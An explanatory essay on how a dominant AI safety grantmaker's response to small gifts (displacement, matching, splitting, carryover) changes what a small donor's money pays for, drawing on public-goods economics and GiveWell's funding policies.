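# How a dominant funder's response changes what a small donor's AI safety gift pays for

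## Who funds AI safety, and why donors divide money by timeline

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Charitable donations pay for much of it, and most of that money comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Suppose a donor expects AI to upend the world economy within a few years. She gives $10,000 to a team building tools to monitor the AI systems that companies will run in 2027 and 2028. The tools will help only if she is right about the timing. If the upheaval comes in 2045, they will have been obsolete for a decade or more. Suppose also that Coefficient had already reviewed the team and planned to cover its whole budget. When it learns of her gift, it gives the team $10,000 less and spends that money on something else, so the team's budget is the same as it would have been without her.

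Donors call it funging (from "fungible") or displacement when a large funder gives less to a project because a small donor gave to it, and uses the money elsewhere. In effect, the small donor has paid for whatever Coefficient did with the $10,000 it didn't give to the project, which might be another project for the next few years or malaria nets.

### Timelines, gaps and bars

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People in the field call their estimates of when it will arrive "timelines". Short timelines are a few years, and long ones are a decade or more. Coefficient Giving's leaders have moved toward shorter timelines. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had recently made much more accurate predictions than he had. Emily Oehlsen, the president,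 reported in Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that her timelines had also shortened, partly because of AI companies' revenue growth and partly because of her daily use of their products. She said she was uncertain and thought most of Coefficient's work was worth doing even under long timelines.

A short-timeline project, such as the monitoring tools, is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives within a few years. A long-timeline project, such as a doctoral scholarship, is useful mainly if it takes a decade or more. A student who starts in the autumn of 2027 finishes around 2032 and then needs some years to build a research group. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, that student will be only about halfway through the doctorate.

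Slow work of this sort can do very well given time. In 2019 Coefficient granted $250,000 to a side project by some students around Stanford who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The program had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which by Berger's account now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 scholars and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A donor in 2019 who expected transformative AI by 2021 would have had little reason to fund it.

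A gift's expected value depends on how much good it would do on a given timeline and how likely the donor thinks that timeline is. Suppose a donor puts the chance of AI arriving early at 60 percent. Suppose $10,000 of monitoring work does 100 units of good, but only if AI comes early, while $10,000 of scholarships does 200 units, but only if AI comes late. The monitoring work is then worth 60 units in expectation and the scholarships 80, so the scholarships are the better gift even though she thinks early arrival is more likely. If she raises her estimate to 70 percent, the monitoring work becomes the better gift, at 70 units against 60. Hardly anyone knows these probabilities to within ten percentage points, and many donors respond by giving some money to each kind of work.

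The marginal value of money, meaning the good that the next dollar does, also depends on how much the work has already received, and it usually falls as funding grows. A monitoring team uses its first $300,000 to hire the engineers it can't start without, while its fourth $300,000 may buy a more polished version of the same tool. Berger describes Coefficient's traditional method as moving money toward the funds where an extra dollar would do more good, until it would do roughly as much in any of them. A small donor outside Coefficient can reason the same way by looking at where the field's money goes, deciding which kind of timeline is getting too little, and giving to work that fits it.

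A funding gap is the further money a project could use at or above a stated level of cost-effectiveness. The size of the gap depends on that level, so the same team can have a gap of $1 million for a donor who is willing to pay for minor refinements and $200,000 for one who isn't.

A funder's bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. In global health, Coefficient requires each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone with an annual income of $50,000, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Coefficient largely funds. Coefficient does not apply that multiplier to AI safety, where grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. It still has some kind of bar there, since Oehlsen expects to keep turning down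 many proposals, including good ones, but donors have no published figure for checking whether a project clears it.

### The money at the end of 2026

Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Oehlsen's September 2026 post, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

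Coefficient Giving's plans in the spring had been more modest. Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would put their time into starting new organizations that could absorb money later. In a hiring notice that spring, Coefficient Giving cited around $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk combined. By September, AI safety alone was on track to exceed that amount, and biosecurity had received more than $150 million in addition.

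Several other figures for the same funder are easy to mix up. The "over $1 billion" that Berger reported for 2025 covers all causes, including farm animals and housing. The $157 million he reported for 2025, up from $46 million, covers only the technical AI safety team. 80,000 Hours puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at over $400 million, based on a number Coefficient shared privately; the gap between that and $351 million may come from a wider definition of the field. The funder also has very large budgets for other causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported that it had committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

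The other funders are smaller and, for the most part, harder to measure.

| Funder | Approximate sum | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Its own forecast, for AI safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026 | Estimate: growth over the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | A pledge across all its causes, most of them outside AI safety |
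| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | A plan; it also funds animal welfare and work on democracy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | A plan, mostly for AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in its first round | A plan; partly money from other funders in this table |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30 million over three years | Money raised, which may exceed money spent |
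| Manifund | About $3 million in the first half of 2026 | Estimate; partly money from other funders in this table |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million | Seed money for a new fund |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of the money in its row is theirs. Its published running total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The estimate for 2026 is double that increase, based on the bold assumption that the second half of the year resembled the first.

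The OpenAI Foundation's row needs the heaviest discount. The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its chair, Bret Taylor, divides the $1 billion among life sciences, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience", and community programs. Only AI resilience overlaps much with AI safety. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, a profile of the man who runs that program, lists its four parts as biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effect of AI on children. By the time the program launched, the foundation had announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for research on the economy. Model safety could receive a large or small share of what remains.

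Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and has made about 100 grants a year in recent years.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the main source of small grants, closed in 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. For years, unknown researchers usually went there for a first grant. EA Funds, which housed it, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and typically makes grants below $150,000.

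Some dollars appear in the table twice. Lightcone Commons is a platform where several funders choose grants and split the cost, and its first backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone Commons also advertises that its team's methods have distributed over $100 million, but that money is part of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an earlier program, Lightspeed Grants, gave out. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making small grants itself in 2026. Coefficient's totals probably include some money from outside donors too, since it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes in 2025.

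None of this changes the ranking much. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the funders' giving for 2026 totals a little over $500 million, using the top of each range and ignoring double counting. Coefficient would still account for roughly two-thirds of that. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient also supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, and its own best guess is that all such funding through mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. These proportions could change considerably in a few years if owners of AI company shares give on the scale Berger expects, about $40 billion a year across all of American philanthropy, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

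Coefficient is a dominant funder, meaning that it supplies so much of the field's money that its response determines how much most projects receive. At $1 billion a year, it commits $10,000 about every five minutes. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. At that rate of funding, the donor's $10,000 would last about two and a half hours.

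A $10,000 gift looks sizable next to the smallest projects. The average Long-Term Future Fund grant was a little under $43,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and $10,000 is two-fifths of that. So a small donor can matter a good deal to one project. She still counts as small because her gifts cannot change how much the next dollar achieves in any part of the field.

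### Coefficient's bets on both timelines

Coefficient plans for more than one timeline for transformative AI. In 2025 Claire Zabel, one of its longest-serving grantmakers on these problems, started a team to work out what the organization should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March 2026 Berger said she was still hiring and sorting through potentially useful projects. The other AI teams divide the field by subject and, according to Oehlsen, hedge across timelines. Berger says the program as a whole has no single theory of how to make AI go well and favors work that looks good across many possible futures.

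The large grants of 2026 fit that description. Coefficient approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution is meant to expand rigorous work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Coefficient also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Any of these grants could prove useful in 2028 and still be useful in 2040.

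Coefficient's published totals break this spending down by subject, not by timeline. They do show that Coefficient already supports both kinds of work the donor with $10,000 is choosing between. Zabel's team is looking for projects in the monitoring team's area, and Coefficient has made grants for the other option, training researchers for the 2030s, since at least 2019.

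## What displacement is and when it is complete

To work out what her $10,000 does for the monitoring team, the donor has to compare what happens if she gives with what happens if she doesn't. She can't tell from the team's bank balance, because it rises by $10,000 on the day her money arrives, whatever Coefficient decides about its own grant months later.

The displacement rate, or d, is the share of a small gift that the large funder withdraws from the same project in response. Suppose the team has a $500,000 funding gap, and Coefficient would fill all of it if the small donor gave nothing.

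| | No gift | Gift, d = 0 | Gift, d = 0.5 | Gift, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor gives | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Coefficient gives | $500,000 | $500,000 | $495,000 | $490,000 |
| Team receives | $500,000 | $510,000 | $505,000 | $500,000 |
| Coefficient has left for other uses | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The team gains the gift multiplied by (1 − d). At d = 1 it gains nothing.

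The blog post *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) describes the same effect from the recipient's side. Funging happens when a $1 gift raises the recipient's funding by substantially less than $1. Other donors' responses can also contribute to that shortfall, so d is a slightly narrower measure.

Only one of the two worlds happens, so d is hard to observe. A team that receives $490,000 may not know whether Coefficient subtracted somebody's gift or cut a budget item it disliked.

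### One project or a whole category

Suppose d is 1 and Coefficient spends the freed $10,000 on another team also building tools for 2027 and 2028. The monitoring team gains nothing, but short-timeline work as a whole gains $10,000, just as it would have with no displacement. If Coefficient buys malaria nets instead, short-timeline work gains nothing either. A donor who chose the team because she admires its engineers would be disappointed in both cases, while a donor who only wanted more money for short-timeline work would be disappointed only if Coefficient bought the nets.

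Displacement can also be zero for the project but complete for the category. Suppose she gives $10,000 to a two-person project that Coefficient would never have funded. Coefficient has nothing to withdraw there, so d is 0 and the project is $10,000 better off. But if Coefficient has a total in mind for short-timeline work, counts her gift toward it and cuts a different team's grant by $10,000, the category is no larger than it would have been without her gift.

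She therefore needs to know d for the project and, separately, where Coefficient's money goes or comes from across the category.

### Four things that resemble displacement

d determines how many extra dollars reach the team, while diminishing returns affect how much good each of those dollars does. When d is 0 in the table, the team gets the full $10,000, but this exceeds its $500,000 gap, so the extra money pays for less valuable work. When d is 1, the team gets no extra money, and the donor has paid for something else, which may be excellent. Diminishing returns are often why a funder withdraws. Once the team has the donor's $10,000, Coefficient's last $10,000 would do more good elsewhere.

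Free-riding can start before anyone has given. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, that donor has an incentive to give the charity nothing. Both therefore have a reason to hide their intentions and wait, and the charity can be short of money in the meantime.

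Small donors can also free-ride on a large one. Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* discusses the worry that if Good Ventures promised to fund GiveWell's top charities in full, other donors would move their money to their own next-best option. The displacement rate excludes these withdrawals by small donors because it covers only what the large funder withdraws after a small donor gives.

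Some donors who expect transformative AI soon suggest earmarking gifts to AI safety organizations for short-timeline work. Suppose an organization has $1 million in unrestricted money and plans to spend $400,000 of it on monitoring tools and $600,000 on scholarships. A donor gives it $10,000 for the tools alone. The organization spends her money on the tools, as promised, and moves $10,000 of its unrestricted money from tools to scholarships. The tools still get $400,000, and the scholarships now get $610,000. No outside funder has responded, so d is 0, but her gift has paid for scholarships, which are long-timeline work.

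An organization can shift only as much as it had planned to spend on the earmarked project. If it had planned to spend $4,000 on the tools, at least $6,000 of her $10,000 gift would be new money for them. If it would never have started the project, it has no money to shift. The same arithmetic applies to an earmarked gift to a grantmaking fund. Shifting and displacement can also happen together. If Coefficient also cuts its grant to the organization by $10,000, both the tools and the scholarships end up with what they would have had without her.

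Finally, a gift can attract more money. Suppose a grantmaker wants to see that the monitoring team has other supporters, and adds $10,000 to its grant because she gave. The team is $20,000 better off and d is −1. A matching offer has the same effect if the large funder would otherwise have kept the money. If the funder would have given the team the same sum anyway, d is 0.

### The neutrality theorem

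In the 1980s, economists proved a version of full displacement for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid for them. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) considers people who each divide their income between their own consumption and voluntary gifts to one public good. It shows that moving income from one giver to another leaves total spending on the good unchanged, even if some givers care about it much more than others do.

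Two neighbors, Ruth and Sam, pay for the upkeep of a shared private road. Ruth has an income of $90,000 and Sam has $60,000. In this simplified example, each is content when the amount they have left to live on equals the total spent on the road. Ruth therefore gives $40,000 and Sam gives $10,000, which puts $50,000 into the road and leaves each of them $50,000 to live on.

Now $5,000 of Ruth's income goes to Sam instead. If neither changed their gift, Ruth would have $45,000 to live on and Sam $55,000, and neither would be content. So Ruth cuts her gift to $35,000 and Sam raises his to $15,000. The road still gets $50,000, and each still has $50,000 to live on.

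Warr's proof generalizes this. Each giver weighs their own consumption against the road's total and doesn't care who paid for it, so at given prices the amount a giver keeps depends only on that total. Let G be the total, Y the givers' combined income and c_i(G) the amount that giver i keeps. Whatever the givers don't keep goes to the road:

Y − G = c_1(G) + c_2(G) + ... + c_n(G)

Individual incomes have dropped out of the equation. Only the combined income is left, and moving money around within the group doesn't alter it.

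This result has a limit, which Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) examined in *On the private provision of public goods*. They confirmed that small redistributions among givers change nothing, and found that larger ones change who gives and, through that, the total. Suppose $15,000 moves from Sam to Ruth. To keep $50,000 for himself, Sam would have to take $5,000 from the road. He can't, so he stops giving and lives on $45,000. Ruth now has $105,000 and splits it evenly, so the road gets $52,500. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996) explain in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?* that small transfers are neutral as long as nobody loses more income than they had been giving voluntarily.

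Taxes work the same way in this model. If the government takes $1,000 from Ruth and spends it on the road, she gives $1,000 less because she knows her money is already going to the road. This full offset is the economists' counterpart of d = 1.

Unlike in these cases, the money for a small donor's gift usually comes from outside the group. The theorem applies only if everyone whose income changes is already a giver. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) point out in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, their review of the theorem, that someone who gives the road nothing has no gift to adjust. If that person loses some income, they just consume less.

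Suppose a visitor who has never paid toward the road gives it $3,000. Ruth and Sam respond as if their combined income had risen by $3,000. They each keep $1,000 more, so their combined gifts fall by $2,000 and the road's total rises by only $1,000, to $51,000. They have displaced two-thirds of the visitor's money.

For a foundation, everything else it could fund plays the part of private consumption in this argument. If Coefficient had an extra $10,000, it would spread the money over all its causes, and only a small share would go to the monitoring team. If that share is 1%, a $10,000 gift from outside leaves the team $100 better off, and d is 0.99. On this reasoning d never quite reaches 1, but for a funder with many other uses for its money, it comes close enough that the difference hardly matters.

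The theorem also assumes that givers care only about the total. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), Andreoni considered people who also get some satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. If Ruth enjoys being the road's main supporter, somebody else's dollar is a poor substitute for hers, so she cuts her gift by less than the theorem implies. Andreoni had reason to doubt that people care only about the total. His *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) had shown that, if they did, the share who give would shrink toward zero as the economy grew, yet real charities have millions of donors.

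This counts strongly against exact neutrality among ordinary givers, but less so among professional grantmakers, whose job is to look at totals. Even so, a program officer may also enjoy having backed a team first.

Laboratory evidence fits the theorem better. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in which researchers unexpectedly moved income between members of a group. The group's total giving did not change, as Warr's theorem implies, but individuals tended to adjust their own gifts by less than the theory predicted.

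Warr's proof covers a single public good, and he noted that it does not extend directly to two or more. This limit matters here because the donor is choosing between two kinds of work. Cornes and Itaya (2004) showed in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that when people give voluntarily to several goods, they typically produce the wrong mix as well as too little overall. A donor might hope to correct the mix with a well-chosen gift.

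Whether a small donor can change how much each cause receives depends partly on who else gives to both. According to Faias and colleagues, neutrality survives on the condition that some givers link the goods by contributing to more than one. For example, one philanthropist might fund only monitoring tools and another only scholarships, while Coefficient funds both. If $10,000 of income moves from the first philanthropist to the second, monitoring loses $10,000 and scholarships gain it. Coefficient then moves $10,000 of its own from scholarships to monitoring, which restores both totals.

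### The argument for full displacement

The theorem describes an equilibrium among people with stable preferences and good information about one another. A donor deciding about one gift needs something more concrete. For the monitoring team, the argument that d equals 1 has five premises:

1. Coefficient values the team's work enough to fund it.
2. Coefficient knows of the gift before it settles its own grant.
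3. Coefficient treats the size of the gap as fixed.
4. Without the gift, Coefficient would have filled the gap.
5. Coefficient can move the money it saves to some other use.

If all the premises hold, Coefficient wants the team to have $500,000, sees that it already has $10,000, gives $490,000 and spends the remaining $10,000 elsewhere. Most ways a premise can fail lower d, though a few raise it above 1.

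**The funder values the project.** If Coefficient thinks the monitoring tools are useless, it gives the team nothing with or without the small donor's gift, so it has nothing to withdraw and d is 0.

A milder disagreement doesn't help the donor. If Coefficient thinks the team should have $500,000, it subtracts her $10,000 from its grant whether she thinks the team should have $900,000 or $9 million. The team's total goes up only once she and like-minded donors have given more than $500,000 between them, because until then Coefficient can offset their gifts by cutting its grant.

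**The funder knows of the gift.** If Coefficient doesn't learn of the $10,000 before paying its own grant in full, d is 0, at least for that year.

GiveWell faced a choice of this kind in 2014. It wanted SCI, a deworming charity, to raise $6.3 million in total. A donor who hoped SCI would get more had told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift. If GiveWell had fully used that information, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million (d = 1). If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million (d = 0). GiveWell worried that fully using the information would teach donors to hide their plans, so it agreed with the donor on a target of $6.8 million (d = 0.5).

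A funder may also expect small gifts without knowing who will make them. Say Coefficient predicts that small donors will give the team $10,000 in total, and budgets $490,000. It budgets that amount whether or not this donor gives, so d for her gift is 0, even though small donors as a group have displaced $10,000. If Coefficient bases next year's prediction on this year's gifts, her gift may still reduce a later grant.

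According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, when givers don't know one another's incomes, a government contribution can displace an equal, smaller or larger amount of private giving.

**The funder treats the gap as fixed.** Suppose the team responds to the gift by planning to hire a part-time tester, and Coefficient agrees the post is worth paying for. The gap grows to $510,000, Coefficient still pays $500,000, and d is 0. If the tester costs $5,000, Coefficient pays $495,000 and d is 0.5.

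A grantmaker can also cut its grant by more than the gift. It might take the $10,000 as a sign that the team can raise money on its own, and cut its grant by $20,000. Then d is 2, and the team is $10,000 worse off than if the donor had given nothing.

Suppose Coefficient had decided to pay $300,000 and leave the other $200,000 to other donors. A $10,000 gift then goes toward the part Coefficient never meant to cover, so the team has $310,000 instead of $300,000, and d is 0.

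Usually the donor can only guess what Coefficient would have done. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would have filled the gap and a 40 percent chance that it would have given nothing, her expected d is 0.6. In the first case, her gift adds nothing to the team's budget. In the second, the team has her $10,000 but is still $490,000 short, and $10,000 may not be enough to do anything useful.

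GiveWell also treats this as a matter of probability when it assesses seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a program of preventive malaria drugs. It put the chance that a government would otherwise pay at zero because it judged the real chance negligible. It also estimated that money freed at the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would do about 14 percent as much good as the malaria program. If the money a donor's gift frees is worth only 14 percent as much to her, displacement removes most of the gift's value, but if it is worth 90 percent as much, she has little reason to worry about d.

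**The funder can move the money.** If Coefficient has already paid the team $500,000 and won't ask for any of it back, d is 0. If it has paid half and can still adjust the second installment, d can still be 1, because Coefficient only needs to subtract $10,000 from the remaining $250,000.

Rounding can also make Coefficient's cut smaller or larger than the gift. GiveWell said in 2014 that it generally aimed for round numbers in Good Ventures' grants. Suppose Coefficient rounds its grants to the nearest $50,000 and a donor gives a team $10,000. If the team's gap was $500,000, the gift reduces it to $490,000, Coefficient still gives $500,000, and d is 0. If the gap was $530,000, Coefficient would have given $550,000 without the gift. With the gift, the gap is $520,000 and Coefficient gives $500,000, so the $10,000 gift reduces Coefficient's grant by $50,000.

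A donor who doesn't know the exact gap has about a one-in-five chance of reducing the grant by $50,000, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected cut is $10,000, so d is still 1 on average.

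## How large funders respond to small donors' gifts

In GiveWell's "giver's dilemma", two donors, Alice and Bob, each have a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to pay. GiveWell recommended that they be open with each other and each pay half of the funding gap. Donors who expect to split the gap this way have no reason to hide their plans.

A foundation can't reach an agreement with thousands of small donors, so it has to pick a rule and let them react to it. In 2014 Good Ventures was giving GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. It could have waited until the giving season ended and then topped each charity up to its target. A donor's choice among those charities would then have had no effect on how much each one received.

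Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season. GiveWell had estimated what individuals would give, but nobody adjusted the grants afterwards, so each gift still raised a charity's total. GiveWell also decided not to post frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, in case one donor's gift led another to hold back. It planned to tell donors only when a charity was sure to receive as much as it could use well.

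### Filling, matching and splitting

A year later, Good Ventures was open to giving the top charities anywhere from $0 to more than $100 million. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Holden Karnofsky, then its co-executive director, compared three rules for choosing the amount.

Under filling, also called funging, a large funder waits to see what individuals give and pays the rest of the funding gap. Under matching, it pays a dollar for every dollar they give. Under splitting, it pays a fixed share of the gap whatever others give.

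The table applies each rule to the monitoring team and its $500,000 gap. Other small donors have already given the team $100,000, and the donor adds her $10,000.

| Rule | Coefficient's grant without and with her gift | Team's total without and with her gift | Team's gain | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling | $400,000, then $390,000 | $500,000, then $500,000 | $0 | 1 |
| Matching, one to one | $100,000, then $110,000 | $200,000, then $220,000 | $20,000 | −1 |
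| Splitting, half the gap | $250,000, then $250,000 | $350,000, then $360,000 | $10,000 | 0 |

Filling is the only one of the three responses that gets the team all the money it needs, but it gives small donors no reason to support the team. Karnofsky thought most small donors wouldn't notice this, but GiveWell didn't want to make recommendations that appealed only to people who misunderstood them. GiveWell expected individuals to give its top charities tens of millions of dollars that year and hoped the sum would grow a great deal. If Good Ventures paid for everything, GiveWell would have to stop recommending those charities to the public.

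Matching gives small donors a strong reason to give, but it lets them decide how much the foundation spends and on what. In the table, matching leaves the team $280,000 short. Splitting helps the team less than filling does and gives donors less incentive to give than matching does. GiveWell chose splitting as the compromise with the fewest serious faults.

GiveWell's 2015 rule made an exception for the most valuable gaps, which totaled $24.9 million and which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. It wanted Good Ventures to pay half of the full list of gaps that suited individual donors, which totaled about $89 million. It recommended the larger of the two sums, $44.4 million, and allocated it to the gaps in order of priority until the money ran out. Karnofsky chose 50 percent largely because it was a round number that nobody could mistake for a forecast. If GiveWell had based the share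 on what it expected individuals to give, the rule would in effect have been a policy of filling the gaps.

In May 2016 Karnofsky discussed the three rules with Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali had not come across splitting. Economists who study fundraising tend to study what fundraisers do, which is mostly matching. He thought splitting was defensible because the foundation moves first, which leaves individuals a definite sum to raise. He compared it to the "1/n rule", under which each of n people who can't communicate does 1/n of a job.

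Ali expected that under filling, donors might take a couple of years to realize that their gifts made no difference. In laboratory experiments, people often start by giving more than theory predicts, then gradually move toward the predicted amount. He was also unsure about matching, because economists hadn't settled whether people give half as much when they know someone will double their gift. If they do, the charity ends up with the same amount as it would without matching.

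The two also discussed combining splitting and filling. The foundation would pay half the gap, wait while individuals give, and then cover part of what remains. GiveWell's notes include two ways of doing the last step, with very different effects on the donor's gift.

In one version, the foundation pays half of the remainder. The monitoring team has $250,000 from Coefficient and $100,000 from small donors, which leaves it $150,000 short, so Coefficient adds $75,000. If the donor gives $10,000, the team is $140,000 short and Coefficient adds $70,000. The team ends up with $5,000 more than it would have had without the gift, so d is 0.5.

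In the other version, Coefficient makes sure the team has at least 80 percent of what it needs, or $400,000. It adds $50,000 without her gift and $40,000 with it, so the team gains nothing from her gift. But if small donors had already given $150,000, the team would have reached 80 percent without a top-up, and her whole $10,000 would be new money. Her d is either 1 or 0, and she can't tell which until the other donors have given.

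### Matching in AI safety

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, replaced its ordinary grants to the Long-Term Future Fund with an offer to match donations. It would add $2 for every $1 the public gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Claire Zabel explained that Open Philanthropy wanted the fund to depend less on its opinion and to find other supporters. She also said the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in the same part of Open Philanthropy's portfolio.

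This was a real match, because the fund received the matching money only if other people gave. Until the match reached its limit, d was −2, and a $10,000 gift brought the fund $30,000.

Open Philanthropy capped its match at $3.5 million, which it would reach once the public had given $1.75 million. EA Funds expected the public to give about $720,000 over the six months, but donors used up the whole match by December 21, more than a month before the deadline. If they would have done so anyway, a donor who gave $10,000 in November only made the match run out slightly sooner, and the fund ended up with just $10,000 more (d = 0). The EA Infrastructure Fund had the same offer but had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then and didn't expect to reach the limit. Each dollar given there still brought in another two from Open Philanthropy.

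The match was also worth less to a donor who valued Open Philanthropy's other grants. If she thought those grants did 90 percent as much good per dollar as the Long-Term Future Fund, moving $2 from them to the fund added 20 cents' worth of good, so her dollar did $1.20 worth in total. If she thought they did only 10 percent as much good, the total was $2.80.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now runs a larger matching program. Applicants can ask for part of their grant as a matching pledge, and they choose the matching rate, the sum they hope to raise and the deadline. An algorithm gives these applications extra weight because the pledge is likely to attract other donors' money. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $9.7 million in matching pledges out of $34.3 million recommended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization,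 had to raise matching donations to receive about $1.4 million of its $1.6 million. The program continued in 2026, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

A gift can trigger matching money even if the donor doesn't know about the pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* counts gifts that donors had already planned, provided the money arrives after the pledge is public and before the deadline. But an organization must qualify for at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter to claim any, so at a rate of 25 cents per dollar, it must first raise $40,000.

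Coefficient can also cancel the effect of another funder's match. Suppose the donor gives the monitoring team $10,000, Jaan Tallinn matches it, and Coefficient fills the remaining gap. Coefficient's grant falls by $20,000, so the team is no better off. The donor's gift has in effect moved $20,000, half of it Tallinn's, to whatever Coefficient does with the money it saved.

### Splitting when gaps carry over

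Splitting protects a small donor's gift in the year she makes it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out in 2016 that this protection can weaken in later years. Carryover is the part of an unfilled funding gap that remains in the next giving period. Her gift reduces the carryover, so when the foundation measures the gap again and funds half of it, its grant is smaller.

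Suppose Coefficient pays half of the team's remaining gap every January, and the donor gives $10,000 in February. The team is $10,000 better off for the rest of the year. Next January the gap is $10,000 smaller than it would have been, so Coefficient pays $5,000 less. The January after that, it pays $2,500 less. If none of the gap expires, the team keeps half of her gift after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

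Shulman gives an extreme example in which a foundation pays half of a charity's remaining funding gap every day. If the gap is $1 billion on December 1, the foundation will have paid all but 47 cents after 31 days. A small donor who gives with three days left adds only an eighth of her gift to the charity's total, because the foundation's last three payments shrink by the rest.

Most funding needs eventually expire. The engineer a team wanted to hire takes another job, or the AI model it wanted to test goes out of use. Coefficient can't meet the need after that, so a donor who met it in time has made a lasting difference.

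Let x be the share of the open gap that expires each year, and s the share of the rest that the large funder then pays. To find the lasting effect of $1 given just after the funder has paid, follow the $1 of need that the gift met and work out what would have happened to it without her:

- During the first year, x of it would have expired. The gift made a lasting difference to that part.
- The funder would have paid for s(1 − x) of it. The gift only saved the funder money there.
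- The remaining (1 − x)(1 − s) would still have been open, and the same thing would have happened to it the next year.

Each year's lasting gain is therefore (1 − x)(1 − s) times the previous year's:

x + x(1 − x)(1 − s) + x(1 − x)²(1 − s)² + ... = x / (1 − (1 − x)(1 − s))

If 10 percent of the gap expires each year and the funder pays half of what remains, $10 of a $100 gift meets needs that were about to expire. The funder would have paid $45 of the other $90. Of the $45 still open, $4.50 would have expired the following year, and so on. The lasting gains add up to $18.18.

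| Share of the gap that expires each year | Lasting gain from $100 | Displaced in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.18 | $81.82 |
| 25% | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 50% | $66.67 | $33.33 |

These are Shulman's figures for the lasting gain, and they assume the donor gives just after the funder has paid. If she gives just before, the funder immediately subtracts half of her gift, and the lasting gains halve to $9.09, $20 and $33.33.

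The formula also covers filling, where s is 1. The lasting effect is then x, so even when the funder always fills the gap, the donor has some influence if needs expire before the funder pays.

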